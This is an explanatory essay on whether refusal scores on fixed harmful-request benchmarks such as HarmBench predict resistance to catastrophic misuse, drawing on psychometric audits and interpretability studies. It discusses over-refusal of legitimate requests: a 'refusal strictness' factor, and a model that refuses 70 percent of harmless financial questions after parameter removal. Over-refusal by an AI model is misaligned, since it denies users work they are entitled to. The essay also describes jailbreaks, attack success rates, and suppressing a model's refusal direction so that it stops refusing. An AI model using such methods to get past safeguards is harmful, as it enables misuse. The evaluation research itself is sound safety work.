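# Does refusing a fixed list of harmful requests predict robustness to catastrophic misuse?

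## What a misuse benchmark measures and what it is asked to predict

A misuse benchmark is a fixed list of harmful requests that researchers give an AI model to see how often it refuses. A typical list has a few hundred items, called listed behaviors, ranging from insults and fraud to malware and weapons. The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model or its filters decline to answer in substance.

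Outside groups use such scores to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), a score sheet covering eight AI developers, includes results on one such list, *HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.98 out of 1, and xAI's Grok-4 scores 0.40.

People naturally read more into that gap than the list contains. They might expect a model that declines nearly every listed request to also withhold help from someone who wants to make a biological weapon or shut down a hospital's network. These are examples from catastrophic domains, areas where misuse could cause mass harm, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and major cyberattacks. Whether that expectation holds became a practical question in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new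 models because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent test only known risks defined in advance, and 79 percent use pass/fail rates as their main or only metric. They also object that the field's language conflates resistance to specific prompts with safety in general.

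### Refusal training, filters and jailbreaks

Developers train a language model to refuse after it has first learned from an enormous body of text. Before this further training, the model will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. The common next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. If the raters score instructions for a crime poorly and polite refusals well, the model learns to refuse. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they build attacks on their own model and train it to refuse those as well. All this training gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a rule to look up, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers still find it hard to specify the behavior they want precisely enough for models to show it reliably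 across real uses.

Filters are separate from the model. An input filter checks the request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Either can block an exchange regardless of how the model would have responded. Developers now commonly combine these layers because one may catch what another misses. A benchmark score obtained through a company's public interface may therefore reflect the model, the filters, or both.

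A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. It is universal if it works on most requests in a domain. A jailbreak changes the wording around a request but keeps the harmful aim, so it shows where a model will answer a request that it declines when asked plainly. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when someone is trying to defeat the safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reports how much each system's results differ between plain requests and jailbreak attempts for each type of hazard. It found that attacks often substantially weaken safeguards that hold up on unmodified prompts, including for highly sensitive hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that attackers still succeed at a high rate, although developers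 have made progress.

### HarmBench, step by step

HarmBench is a good example because its construction is well documented and much later work reuses its items. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, which they used as a guide while writing behaviors by hand. A behavior qualified if it would violate a law or norm in a way that most reasonable people would not want from a public model.

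The HarmBench team also wanted a good share of items on which a model would help more than a search engine does. One author spent ten minutes trying to answer each of 20 randomly chosen behaviors with Google. Half of the sample from AdvBench, an earlier list, could be answered this way, but none of the sample from HarmBench's more detailed items could. The team removed or rewrote dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Their example is a question about a laboratory technique in genetic engineering, which students and researchers plausibly ask far more often than attackers do.

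The second filter makes for a clean test, because refusal is nearly always the right answer to the requests that remain. But it also weakens the inference from refusal to robustness against catastrophic misuse, because it removes questions that look like ordinary biology, and a competent person working toward a biological weapon would probably ask many of those.

The result was 510 behaviors, 110 of which come with an image. The other 400 are text only, and each has two labels. The functional label describes the form of the request. 200 standard behaviors are short and self-contained, 100 contextual behaviors come with a background passage that the request refers to, and 100 copyright behaviors ask for protected text. The semantic label gives the category of harm.

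| Harm category | Text items | Share of 400 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 25% | Books, song lyrics |
| Cybercrime and intrusion | 67 | 17% | Hacking, malware, defeating CAPTCHAs |
| Misinformation | 65 | 16% | Propaganda, election interference, defamation |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 16% | Fraud, theft, violent crime, trafficking |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 14% | Chemical and biological weapons, illegal drugs |
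| Harassment and bullying | 25 | 6% | Hate speech, encouraging self-harm |
| General harm | 22 | 6% | Graphic content, unsafe practices, privacy violations |

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) ran all 300 items outside copyright and reports their counts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited the version in HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Their set had 398 items, including the same 56 chemical or biological items and 67 cybercrime items.

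HarmBench then splits the full list into 100 validation behaviors, for developing attacks and defenses, and 410 test behaviors, for evaluation only. It forbids tuning on the test behaviors or on any that are identical in meaning. The split is stratified, with behaviors sampled from every combination of form and harm category so that both sets have roughly the same make-up. The test set therefore contains new behaviors but no new kinds of harm.

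To run the benchmark, a researcher picks an attack method and a model. The method turns each behavior into one or more test cases, the model answers each in up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and a judge marks every answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. If a behavior has N test cases, then

attack success rate = (test cases the judge marks as successes) / N.

The 2024 study used 18 methods, 16 of them on text. One of the text methods was a baseline that submitted the behavior as written, with no attempt at evasion.

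Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 13B to judge responses for everything except copyright. Its judgments matched human labels 93.2 percent of the time. A response meets the standard if the tested model clearly tried to do what the behavior describes, even if the code it wrote has bugs. They chose this standard to separate a model's willingness from its competence, since otherwise a weak model would look safe just because it was weak. Copyright items get a stricter test, in which a program compares the response with the protected text.

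The models in that study are long superseded, and the results are now history, but they show well how much depends on the condition of the test. On standard behaviors asked plainly, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat both had an attack success rate of 0.0 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had 7.0 percent. Under whichever available attack worked best on each, the figures were 2.0, 36.0 and 81.9 percent. Someone who had only the plain requests to go on would have called the first two models equal and the third nearly as good. (Claude 2 also had the benefit of filters that the researchers could not switch off, so its figure does not describe the model alone.)

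No attack worked on all 33 models, and no model withstood every attack. Within a model family, size made no difference to robustness, so the team attributed robustness to training data and methods. They also trained their own model against a single attack method. On standard behaviors, that attack then succeeded 0.0 percent of the time, while a different one succeeded 76.5 percent of the time.

HELM Safety uses the same 400 items without the attack methods. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends each behavior to the model directly and grades the reply with its own judge. The scores in the Future of Life Institute's comparison are of this kind. A model's "HarmBench score" can therefore refer to how it handles plain requests or to how well it resists attack, and the 2024 figures show that the two may differ greatly.

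### Scoring answers instead of counting refusals

A count of refusals treats every other reply as a success for the attacker, including replies that are useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has a language model grade each answer on three points: whether it refused (1 if so, 0 if not), how specific it is, and how convincing it is. The last two start as marks from 1 to 5, which the evaluator rescales to run from 0 to 1. Then

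score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

StrongREJECT gives a score of 0 to both refusals and rambling non-answers. A reply rated 3 out of 5 for specificity and 5 out of 5 for being convincing has those ratings rescaled to 0.5 and 1, so it scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. If two models each fail to refuse half of a list, but one gives complete answers and the other gives rambling non-answers, their refusal rates are identical and their average StrongREJECT scores are 0.5 and 0.

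Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers to jailbreak attempts. Searching the text for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale, whereas StrongREJECT's grader was off by 0.01 on average. HarmBench's judge did about as well on this measure, even though it gives only yes-or-no ratings. They also found that the jailbreaks that most increased a model's willingness to answer tended to make its answers worse, which helps explain the inflated claims of success.

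StrongREJECT is still a fixed list. It has 313 prompts in six categories, none of them devoted to chemical or biological weapons. It uses questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would do no damage. This precaution is sensible, but it also excludes questions that require rare expertise. The score measures how usable an answer is, which is a better proxy for harm than the number of refusals, but still a rough one.

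### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that refusal scores predict robustness to catastrophic misuse could mean three things. It could mean that the scores rank models correctly, so that a model with a better score is harder to misuse. It could mean that a model that refuses 95 percent of the list will also refuse about 95 percent of requests in a domain the list does not cover. Or it could mean that a high enough score rules out a serious failure. These claims differ greatly in strength, but it is easy to treat evidence for the first as evidence for all three.

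An invented example with four models shows how what a benchmark measures can differ from what it is used to predict. The last column is based on 10,000 hypothetical attempts by attackers to get a full answer to one extremely dangerous request.

| Model (invented) | Refusal rate on the list | Refusal rate in a new domain | Full answers in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 70% | 40 |
| B | 95% | 55% | 90 |
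| C | 88% | 35% | 300 |
| D | 70% | 10% | 2,000 |

The list ranks the models in the same order as the other columns do, with model A best and model D worst throughout. A study that reported only the rank correlation, which is 1, would miss that the list overstates refusal in the new domain by 29 points for model A and by 60 for model D. Even model A gives a full answer once in 250 attempts, so an attacker who makes 250 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one.

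Real data show a milder version of the same thing. At launch, the *HELM Safety* leaderboard (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on HarmBench's plain requests and on versions altered by one automated attack. Scores fell by 25.9 percent on average under attack, ranging from about 10 percent for GPT-4o mini to 56 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The order of the models held up fairly well; the rank correlation works out at roughly 0.77, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in both conditions. But GPT-4 Turbo led GPT-4o mini by 0.898 to 0.849 on plain requests and trailed it by 0.602 to 0.765 under attack. The test used only one attack on the same listed harms, so it did not cover any new domain.

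Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. A company choosing between two chatbots for customer service may need only the ordering. A benchmark can't provide even that once nearly every model passes, as Stewart and colleagues found for three of the four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety. A developer estimating how much misuse a release will allow needs the level. Someone deciding whether a model that could help with a pandemic agent is fit for release needs something close to the last meaning, which a list of a few hundred requests is least able to provide. HELM Safety states that it cannot designate models as safe, and that the best performers are still very likely to behave unsafely in some cases.

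### How far from the list

Whether a prediction is reasonable also depends on how far it has to reach, and a request can be new in several ways.

An unlisted request can still belong to a listed category, such as another fraud scheme where the list already has several. Most research that reports results on held-out test items tests this kind of request. For example, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained a model on 100 HarmBench prompts and tested it on 100 others from the same list. HarmBench's own split between validation and test items also tests this kind of request, and a good result there is evidence that a model has learned more than the wording of its examples.

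Predicting how a model will behave on a new category of harm is a larger extrapolation. Researchers study it with a held-out category, which they leave out of training and use only for testing. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trained models on harassment examples and then measured harm rates on chemical and biological items. The rate in one category may not carry over to another, since a single model can behave very differently across categories. One version of Mistral Large in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* complied with 35 percent of the 300 items overall, but with 4 percent of the harassment items and 72 percent of the misinformation items. The weakest category also differs between models. In the original HarmBench study, misinformation was the easiest category to elicit from the Llama 2 and GPT models, while the chemical and biological category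 was the easiest for Baichuan 2 and Starling.

The form of a request can also change while the harm stays in a familiar category. A user might pursue the same aim through a single question, a request about an attached document, or a long task for an AI agent that uses tools. HarmBench's contextual behaviors cover a small part of this variation. When asked directly, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 complied with 10 percent of standard behaviors and 52 percent of contextual ones. The two groups also differ in what they request, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 42-point gap.

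A person seeking serious help with a pathogen would probably differ from the benchmark in several ways at once, by asking for something no list contains, at a more expert level than the listed requests, and over a long technical conversation.

Benchmarks do include biology and cyber misuse. HarmBench has 123 text items in those two categories, nearly a third of its total. But the items cover little of each field, and some are far from catastrophic. The 56 chemical and biological items include illegal drugs, and the 67 cybercrime items include getting past CAPTCHAs. Item counts can also overstate a list's coverage. AdvBench has 520 prompts, but Souly and colleagues found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions, and Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviors in the whole set. There is also a limit to how dangerous a public item can be, and HarmBench's team cut anything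 from its background passages that might give an attacker real help. A catastrophic request that isn't on the list will therefore often fall in a category that is, but involve one of the many capabilities that the category's few dozen items don't cover.

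## Whether refusal is one trait or several

A person's score on a 100-word vocabulary test is a fair predictor of how well they know thousands of other words, because people who know more of the tested words usually know more of the others. A list of harmful requests can work the same way only if models have some general tendency to refuse across requests. If a model's willingness to write a phishing email were unrelated to its willingness to help with a nerve agent, refusing the first would not predict refusing the second.

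In psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental attributes, a construct is the attribute that a test should measure. A score has construct validity to the extent that it measures that attribute. In their audit of HELM Safety, Stewart and colleagues apply a strict version of this idea, in which a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The construct they consider is "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating prompts. They tested whether a single attribute of this kind exists, but not whether it causes the differences in scores.

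Their data are the leaderboard's item-by-item results for 81 models, downloaded in June 2026. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade each answer on a five-point scale, and the team counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it the top mark. This threshold is strict because an answer that one judge marks down by a single point counts the same as full compliance. Any blind spot the two judges share also affects the results.

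### Saturation and restriction of range

HELM Safety averages scores from five datasets, one on social bias and four on responses to harmful requests. On three of those four (SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful part of XSTest), Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. These three tests are saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes and the scores no longer distinguish between models. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average of 0.67, so it was the only one with enough variation to analyze item by item.

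HarmBench scores are also clustering near the maximum. The 33 models in the pool with open or similarly accessible weights averaged 0.507, but OpenAI's 21 models averaged 0.866 and Anthropic's 11 averaged 0.889. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found 19 of 77 models at 0.95 or above on HarmBench, and 67 of 77 above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page already lists the benchmark as saturated. It doesn't meet the definition in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which calls a benchmark saturated when the best model beats the median model by less than 5 percent of the scale. HarmBench still separates weak models from strong ones, but it separates strong ones from each other poorly. The newest models in the audit's pool are from November 2025, so the clustering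 is probably worse among current models.

Saturation does more than blur a ranking. It also conceals relationships between the test and anything else, an effect known as restriction of range. Suppose that in a varied pool of models, true refusal rates on a list have a standard deviation of 0.20 and correlate at 0.80 with resistance to misuse in some other domain. Now suppose that the models bunch up near the ceiling, while the underlying relationship and the scatter around it stay the same. If the spread shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation r becomes

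r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

| Standard deviation of refusal rates | Correlation with the other domain | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 2% |

Sampling error makes this worse. For a model with a true refusal rate of 0.95, the random choice of 100 items typically shifts the score by √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 0.022. This is larger than the real spread in the last row and would lower the observed correlation to about 0.09.

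So a weak correlation between a saturated refusal score and, say, a test of biological misuse doesn't mean the two are unrelated, though the saturated score can't provide evidence that they are related either.

### Modeling single answers

A model might pass 90 percent of the harassment items and 60 percent of the misinformation items because the misinformation items are harder, or because passing each kind reflects a separate tendency. Pass rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, can distinguish them because it estimates both each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Here the test-takers are AI models, and "ability" means a tendency to pass.

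The usual version is the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model. It gives the probability that model i passes item j as

P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

θ is the model's ability. b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

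Suppose two models with abilities of 1 and −1 answer an item of difficulty 0. If the item's discrimination is 2, the models pass with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so a single answer is informative. If its discrimination is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and telling the models apart takes many such items.

This approach recovers some differences between models that saturated scores hide. On Anthropic Red Team, Spagliardi and colleagues estimated abilities from 1.19 to 6.06 for models whose raw scores were all above 0.95. But on 1,000 items, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 failures and one failure, so the finer ranking depends on few answers.

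To allow for several tendencies, a statistical model can give each language model several abilities and sum a × (θ − b) over them. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models with one ability, models with two to ten abilities that the software defined, and two models with fixed groupings. One of these two has a separate ability for each of HarmBench's three forms of request (standard, contextual and copyright), and the other has one for each of HarmBench's seven harm categories.

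They then checked which version best predicted answers it had not been fitted to. They hid a random fifth of the answers, fitted each model to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. Always predicting a 0.67 chance of passing would give a log-loss of about 0.634. The last column below converts each log-loss into a typical value of p.

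| Statistical model | Abilities | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess for every answer | 0 | 0.634 | 53% |
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch (all items discriminate equally) | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| 3PL (2PL plus a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| 2PL, groupings left to the software | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| 2PL, by form of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
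| 2PL, by harm category | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

Stewart and colleagues rightly use the 3PL's 0.322, rather than the 2PL's 0.470, as the best case for one ability. The 0.470 looks like strong evidence against a single trait, but it probably reflects a fitting problem. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so a well-fitted 2PL should do at least as well on the answers used for fitting, yet it did worse even on those.

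Compared with that figure, the gain from extra abilities is consistent but modest. On each of the five splits, all 20 fits of the three-ability model, from different random starting points, beat every 3PL fit. One ability is therefore not enough, but together with the items' difficulties it provides about 82 percent of the seven-ability model's improvement over constant guessing. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted the even simpler Rasch model to the same leaderboard's HarmBench results. Given one passed and one failed answer from the held-out data, that model gives the passed answer the higher chance of passing 92 percent of the time.

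Stewart and colleagues prefer a model with three abilities to one with seven because it predicts almost as well and has 324 fewer values to estimate. They don't claim that three is the true number of abilities.

### How closely the categories move together

In the fitted models, abilities in the different harm categories generally correlate with one another at about 0.65 to 0.85, except for copyright, which correlates with the others at only 0.34 to 0.64. Stewart and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to memorization, because whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorized the lyric in training, which has little to do with declining a dangerous request.

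Copyright requests make up a quarter of the list, so they alone could have made refusal look like more than one trait. The team removed them and compared a model with one ability to a model with two, one for standard and one for contextual requests. The log-loss was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with two, and the two-ability model did better on all five new splits. The gap is much smaller than on the full list. The one-ability model is also a 2PL, the type that went wrong before, so part of the gap could again come from how the model was fitted. The team concludes only that some further structure remains, not that standard and contextual refusal are distinct constructs.

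Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two abilities have in common, which is about 42 percent for a correlation of 0.65 and about 72 percent for 0.85. Other ways of expressing these correlations may be more useful for comparing models, but they assume that abilities roughly follow a bell curve.

| | Correlation 0.65 | Correlation 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 42% | 72% |
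| Chance that two random models are in the same order in both categories | 73% | 82% |
| Chance that a model one standard deviation above average in one category is below average in the other | 20% | 5% |

These numbers are useful for ranking models. If one model refuses more fraud and harassment requests than another, it probably also refuses more requests about weapons, and this becomes more likely as the gap widens.

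These correlations are much less reassuring for claims about a single domain. Between 28 and 58 percent of the variation in one category is independent of the other, and at a correlation of 0.65, one in five models that look clearly better than average on the first category is worse than average on the second. That is a large risk for a company deciding whether a model is safe to release if the second category is biological weapons. Even with a high correlation, every model could also refuse far less often in one category than in the other.

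The agreement is likely to be weaker in practice, for two reasons. First, these are correlations between estimated abilities, with the noise of individual items removed, and actual scores on a few dozen items would agree less. Second, the pool ranges from small open models to the leading commercial ones of 2025, but the best models are the ones capable enough for catastrophic misuse to be a concern. If two categories correlate at 0.75 across the pool, and the spread among the best models is half as wide, the formula for restriction of range gives a correlation of only 0.49 among them.

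Stewart and colleagues report ranges rather than the full table of correlations, so readers cannot tell where the chemical and biological category falls within the 0.65 to 0.85 band. It might be one of the most typical categories or one of the least.

### When equally able models answer differently

The audit's other test uses information from outside the answers, namely who built each model. Psychometricians say an item shows differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability pass it at different rates, which suggests that the item measures something besides what it was meant to measure. For example, a reading test with a passage about cricket may favor children who know the game over equally good readers who don't.

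Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11. They sorted the models into three bands of estimated ability, compared the two developers' odds of passing each item within each band, and combined the results into one odds ratio per item. For example, if 6 of 8 OpenAI models in a band pass an item (odds of 3 to 1) and 2 of 4 Anthropic models do (odds of 1 to 1), the odds ratio in that band is 3. The team then simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which the developer made no difference and recorded the most extreme ratio in each set. They flagged a real item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95 percent of those recorded.

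This method flagged 13 of the 398 items when the team matched models on overall HarmBench ability. One flag remained when they matched models separately within standard, contextual and copyright requests. Matching within the seven harm categories left two, both in cybercrime and intrusion. A second method, which uses each model's exact ability instead of bands, flagged 17 items based on overall ability, two based on ability within the three request types, and five based on ability within the seven categories, four of them in cybercrime. Neither method flagged any chemical or biological items.

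A single score that mixed several tendencies would produce this drop. Suppose two companies' models have the same overall score, but one company's are stronger on direct requests and the other's on copyright. Individual items will then look biased toward one company or the other until the models are compared within each type.

The drop also has a less reassuring explanation, because ability within a category is estimated from the same items being tested. If a company had trained its models especially hard against cyberattacks, they would appear to have high cybercrime ability, and the matching would remove the difference. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the lack of flags as evidence that developers are alike. The groups are also small, and models from the same company share training methods, so the 21 models amount to far fewer than 21 independent cases. That dependence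 may have inflated the original count of 13 flags.

### What the common tendency might be

All of this comes from one benchmark and one pair of judges, and Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's own judge. Studies of other request lists support a strong common factor, but they differ on how much variation it leaves unexplained.

The best evidence for a single trait is in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), who describe safety as primarily unidimensional. They gave 61 model configurations the harmful prompts in MultiJail, which cover 18 types of harm in ten languages, and collected ten answers to each prompt. They then used factor analysis, which looks for the few underlying dimensions that best account for a table of results. The strongest dimension accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next,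 above the team's minimum ratio of 3. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

The 61 configurations, however, are different settings of only 16 models. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers up to 28 percent of the time, while no GPT, Claude or DeepSeek configuration exceeded 7 percent. Some of that dominant dimension may be the difference between Grok and the other models.

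Even with the strong general tendency in these data, models have different weak spots. Zhang and colleagues ranked the 18 harm types by difficulty for each configuration. Agreement between the rankings was 0.465 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.46 between any two configurations. Fraud's rank varied especially widely, with the middle half of configurations spread over ten places.

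In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate ability for each of 134 models on each of eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance between models and three explained 77 percent, though they say the data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another list of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. This is direct evidence that refusal on a fixed list can predict refusal of other requests, at least similar ones.

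AdvBench, however, fell under a different factor, together with a health benchmark. The researchers named that factor "contextual harm", but the two may have grouped together because of how they are scored. They are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching the answer for set phrases.

Desai and colleagues provide some evidence for that explanation. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on different refusal benchmarks often correlated weakly, sometimes at or below zero. Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. For example, model rankings on one multiple-choice refusal test were similar to those on other multiple-choice tests, but not to those on refusal tests with written answers. The 0.89 may therefore be partly due to HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both using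 language models as judges. Desai and colleagues add that refusal may have several dimensions, so benchmarks can agree weakly without being badly made.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with high ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate, safe requests. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77. They call the common factor "refusal strictness" and point out that a model can raise its safety score by refusing more of everything. Desai and colleagues saw the same opposition between refusal and over-refusal. An audit of benchmarks for AI agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), found no link with over-refusal for one of them, AgentHarm, but it had data on only 17 models.

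If a model refuses mostly because of alarming wording, its refusals should carry over well to unlisted requests that also sound alarming, but less well to the dual-use biology questions that HarmBench removed.

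## How refusal carries over between harm categories inside a model

Stewart and colleagues found that models that refuse more often in one harm category tend to refuse more often in the others. This could happen even if training a model to refuse in one category had no effect on its refusals in the others, because a company that trains its models carefully to refuse fraud requests probably does the same for weapons requests.

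How a model learns to refuse matters most for kinds of requests it wasn't trained on. If it learns to refuse fraud and weapons requests separately, that training won't help it refuse a new kind of harmful request. If it learns something general about harm, training on some categories may also protect against others. Researchers have looked for this general learning by examining and altering models' internals.

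### A single direction for refusal

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and the difference between two such points is a direction. Researchers can estimate a direction for refusal by subtracting averages:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

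In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space governed refusal in the models they studied. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that a growing number of safety tools read or adjust this direction.

Bosco and Srinivasan also found much the same representation in models with very different designs. They trained a harm detector on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and transferred it to Falcon-Mamba 7B, which, unlike Llama, doesn't use attention. The transfer allowed only a rotation of one model's activation space onto the other's, so it could not build a new detector. The detector still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

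A shared route to refusal gives some reason to expect refusal to carry over between harm categories, but a model may still fail to recognize some harmful requests and so not refuse them.

### Removing the parameters behind harmful answers

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. They asked whether a model uses the same parameters, the numbers it learns in training, to produce different kinds of harmful text. To find out, they identified the parameters that matter for one kind, removed them, and checked how that affected the other kinds.

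They began with harmful answers to AdvBench requests. For each answer they computed a loss L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. Each parameter w then got a score:

score = w × (slope of L with respect to w).

The score estimates how L would change if the parameter w were set to zero. If w is 0.5 and the slope is −0.02, the score is −0.01, so setting w to zero would raise L by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer slightly less likely. A negative score therefore marks a parameter that helps produce harmful answers.

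The team averaged each parameter's scores over many answers and selected the parameters with the most negative averages. They kept any that also ranked high for ordinary, harmless tasks and set the other selected parameters to zero. This removed only about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the eight billion in Llama 3.1 8B.

A model that only refused more would look safer without having lost any ability, so the team tested the models with their refusals bypassed. On AdvBench requests, the removal cut the StrongREJECT score, a measure of harmfulness, by 82 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, 95 percent in Qwen2.5 14B and 91 percent in Qwen2.5 32B, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than five percentage points.

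To test transfer between categories, the team had to make sure that the two categories didn't share requests. A request for malware that steals personal data, for example, belongs to both malware and privacy violation. The team had a language model label every AdvBench request with all the categories that applied. To test transfer from category X to category Y, they kept the requests in X but not in Y and checked by hand that none from Y remained. The test requests came from another list, HEx-PHI, and the team removed any of its Y requests that also belonged to X. They ran a test only if at least 50 requests were left for choosing parameters.

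The resulting matrix shows how removing the parameters identified from one harm category affects the models' output when they are tested on another. Harmful output fell substantially for almost all pairs. For instance, removing the parameters identified from malware requests also reduced the models' ability to produce hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

Two controls count against general damage as the explanation. Removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar size changed almost nothing, and the team couldn't remove factual knowledge in the same way without also degrading the models' other abilities. The parameters they found for different harm categories also overlapped more with one another than with those for answering trivia.

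Safety training seems to strengthen this shared structure. Without losing more than five points of trivia accuracy, the team could cut harmful output by 92 percent in the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 48 percent in the version without that training. In OLMo 3 7B, after the model had learned from example answers, removal worked mostly by increasing refusals. After a further stage, in which the model learned to prefer good answers over bad ones, removal impaired harmful output even when the team bypassed refusals. The structure was also clearer in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

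### How far the removal result reaches

These experiments show that producing harmful text depends on shared parameters. Orgad and colleagues found that refusing depends on largely separate ones, and that they could impair either ability while leaving the other largely intact. So a common mechanism for writing malware and hate speech doesn't show that a model trained to refuse hate speech will also refuse malware. Ordinary refusal training adjusts a model in response to examples, and doesn't necessarily change the parameters that this procedure deliberately searches for.

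The removal was also less effective on requests from outside AdvBench. On 150 HEx-PHI requests, again with refusals bypassed, Llama's average score fell from about 0.67 to 0.35. This is a large drop, but the model could still give many harmful answers.

The five test categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation, and none was devoted to biological weapons. The main models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The trend with size gives some reason to expect a shared mechanism in larger models too, but a model that knows much more biology might store that expertise separately, where the removal would miss it.

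Orgad and colleagues also asked the models harmless questions about financial advice, a subject close to some requests that models learn to refuse. Llama refused 2.3 percent of them before the removal and 70.1 percent afterwards. The Qwen models still answered most of the questions after the removal but often apologized first. The structure shared across harm categories therefore seems to reflect the subjects the models have learned to avoid, and not only the danger of the answer.

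### Signals that belong to one category

A model can have a general signal for harm and particular signals for individual categories at the same time. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the two in three open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote pairs of prompts with similar topics and wording, one harmful and one harmless, in 11 categories. The difference in average activations within a category gave a direction v for that category. Pairs from all categories together gave a general direction, which they scaled to length 1 and which is written g here. They then removed the general part:

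particular part = v − (v · g) × g.

In two dimensions, if the general direction g is (1, 0) and a category's direction is (4, 1), the part particular to that category is (0, 1), which has no component along g.

The team added each particular part to the activations of harmless prompts and checked whether the model began to classify the prompts as potentially harmful, and whether it began to refuse them. If the particular parts contained only information about the topic, neither should have happened.

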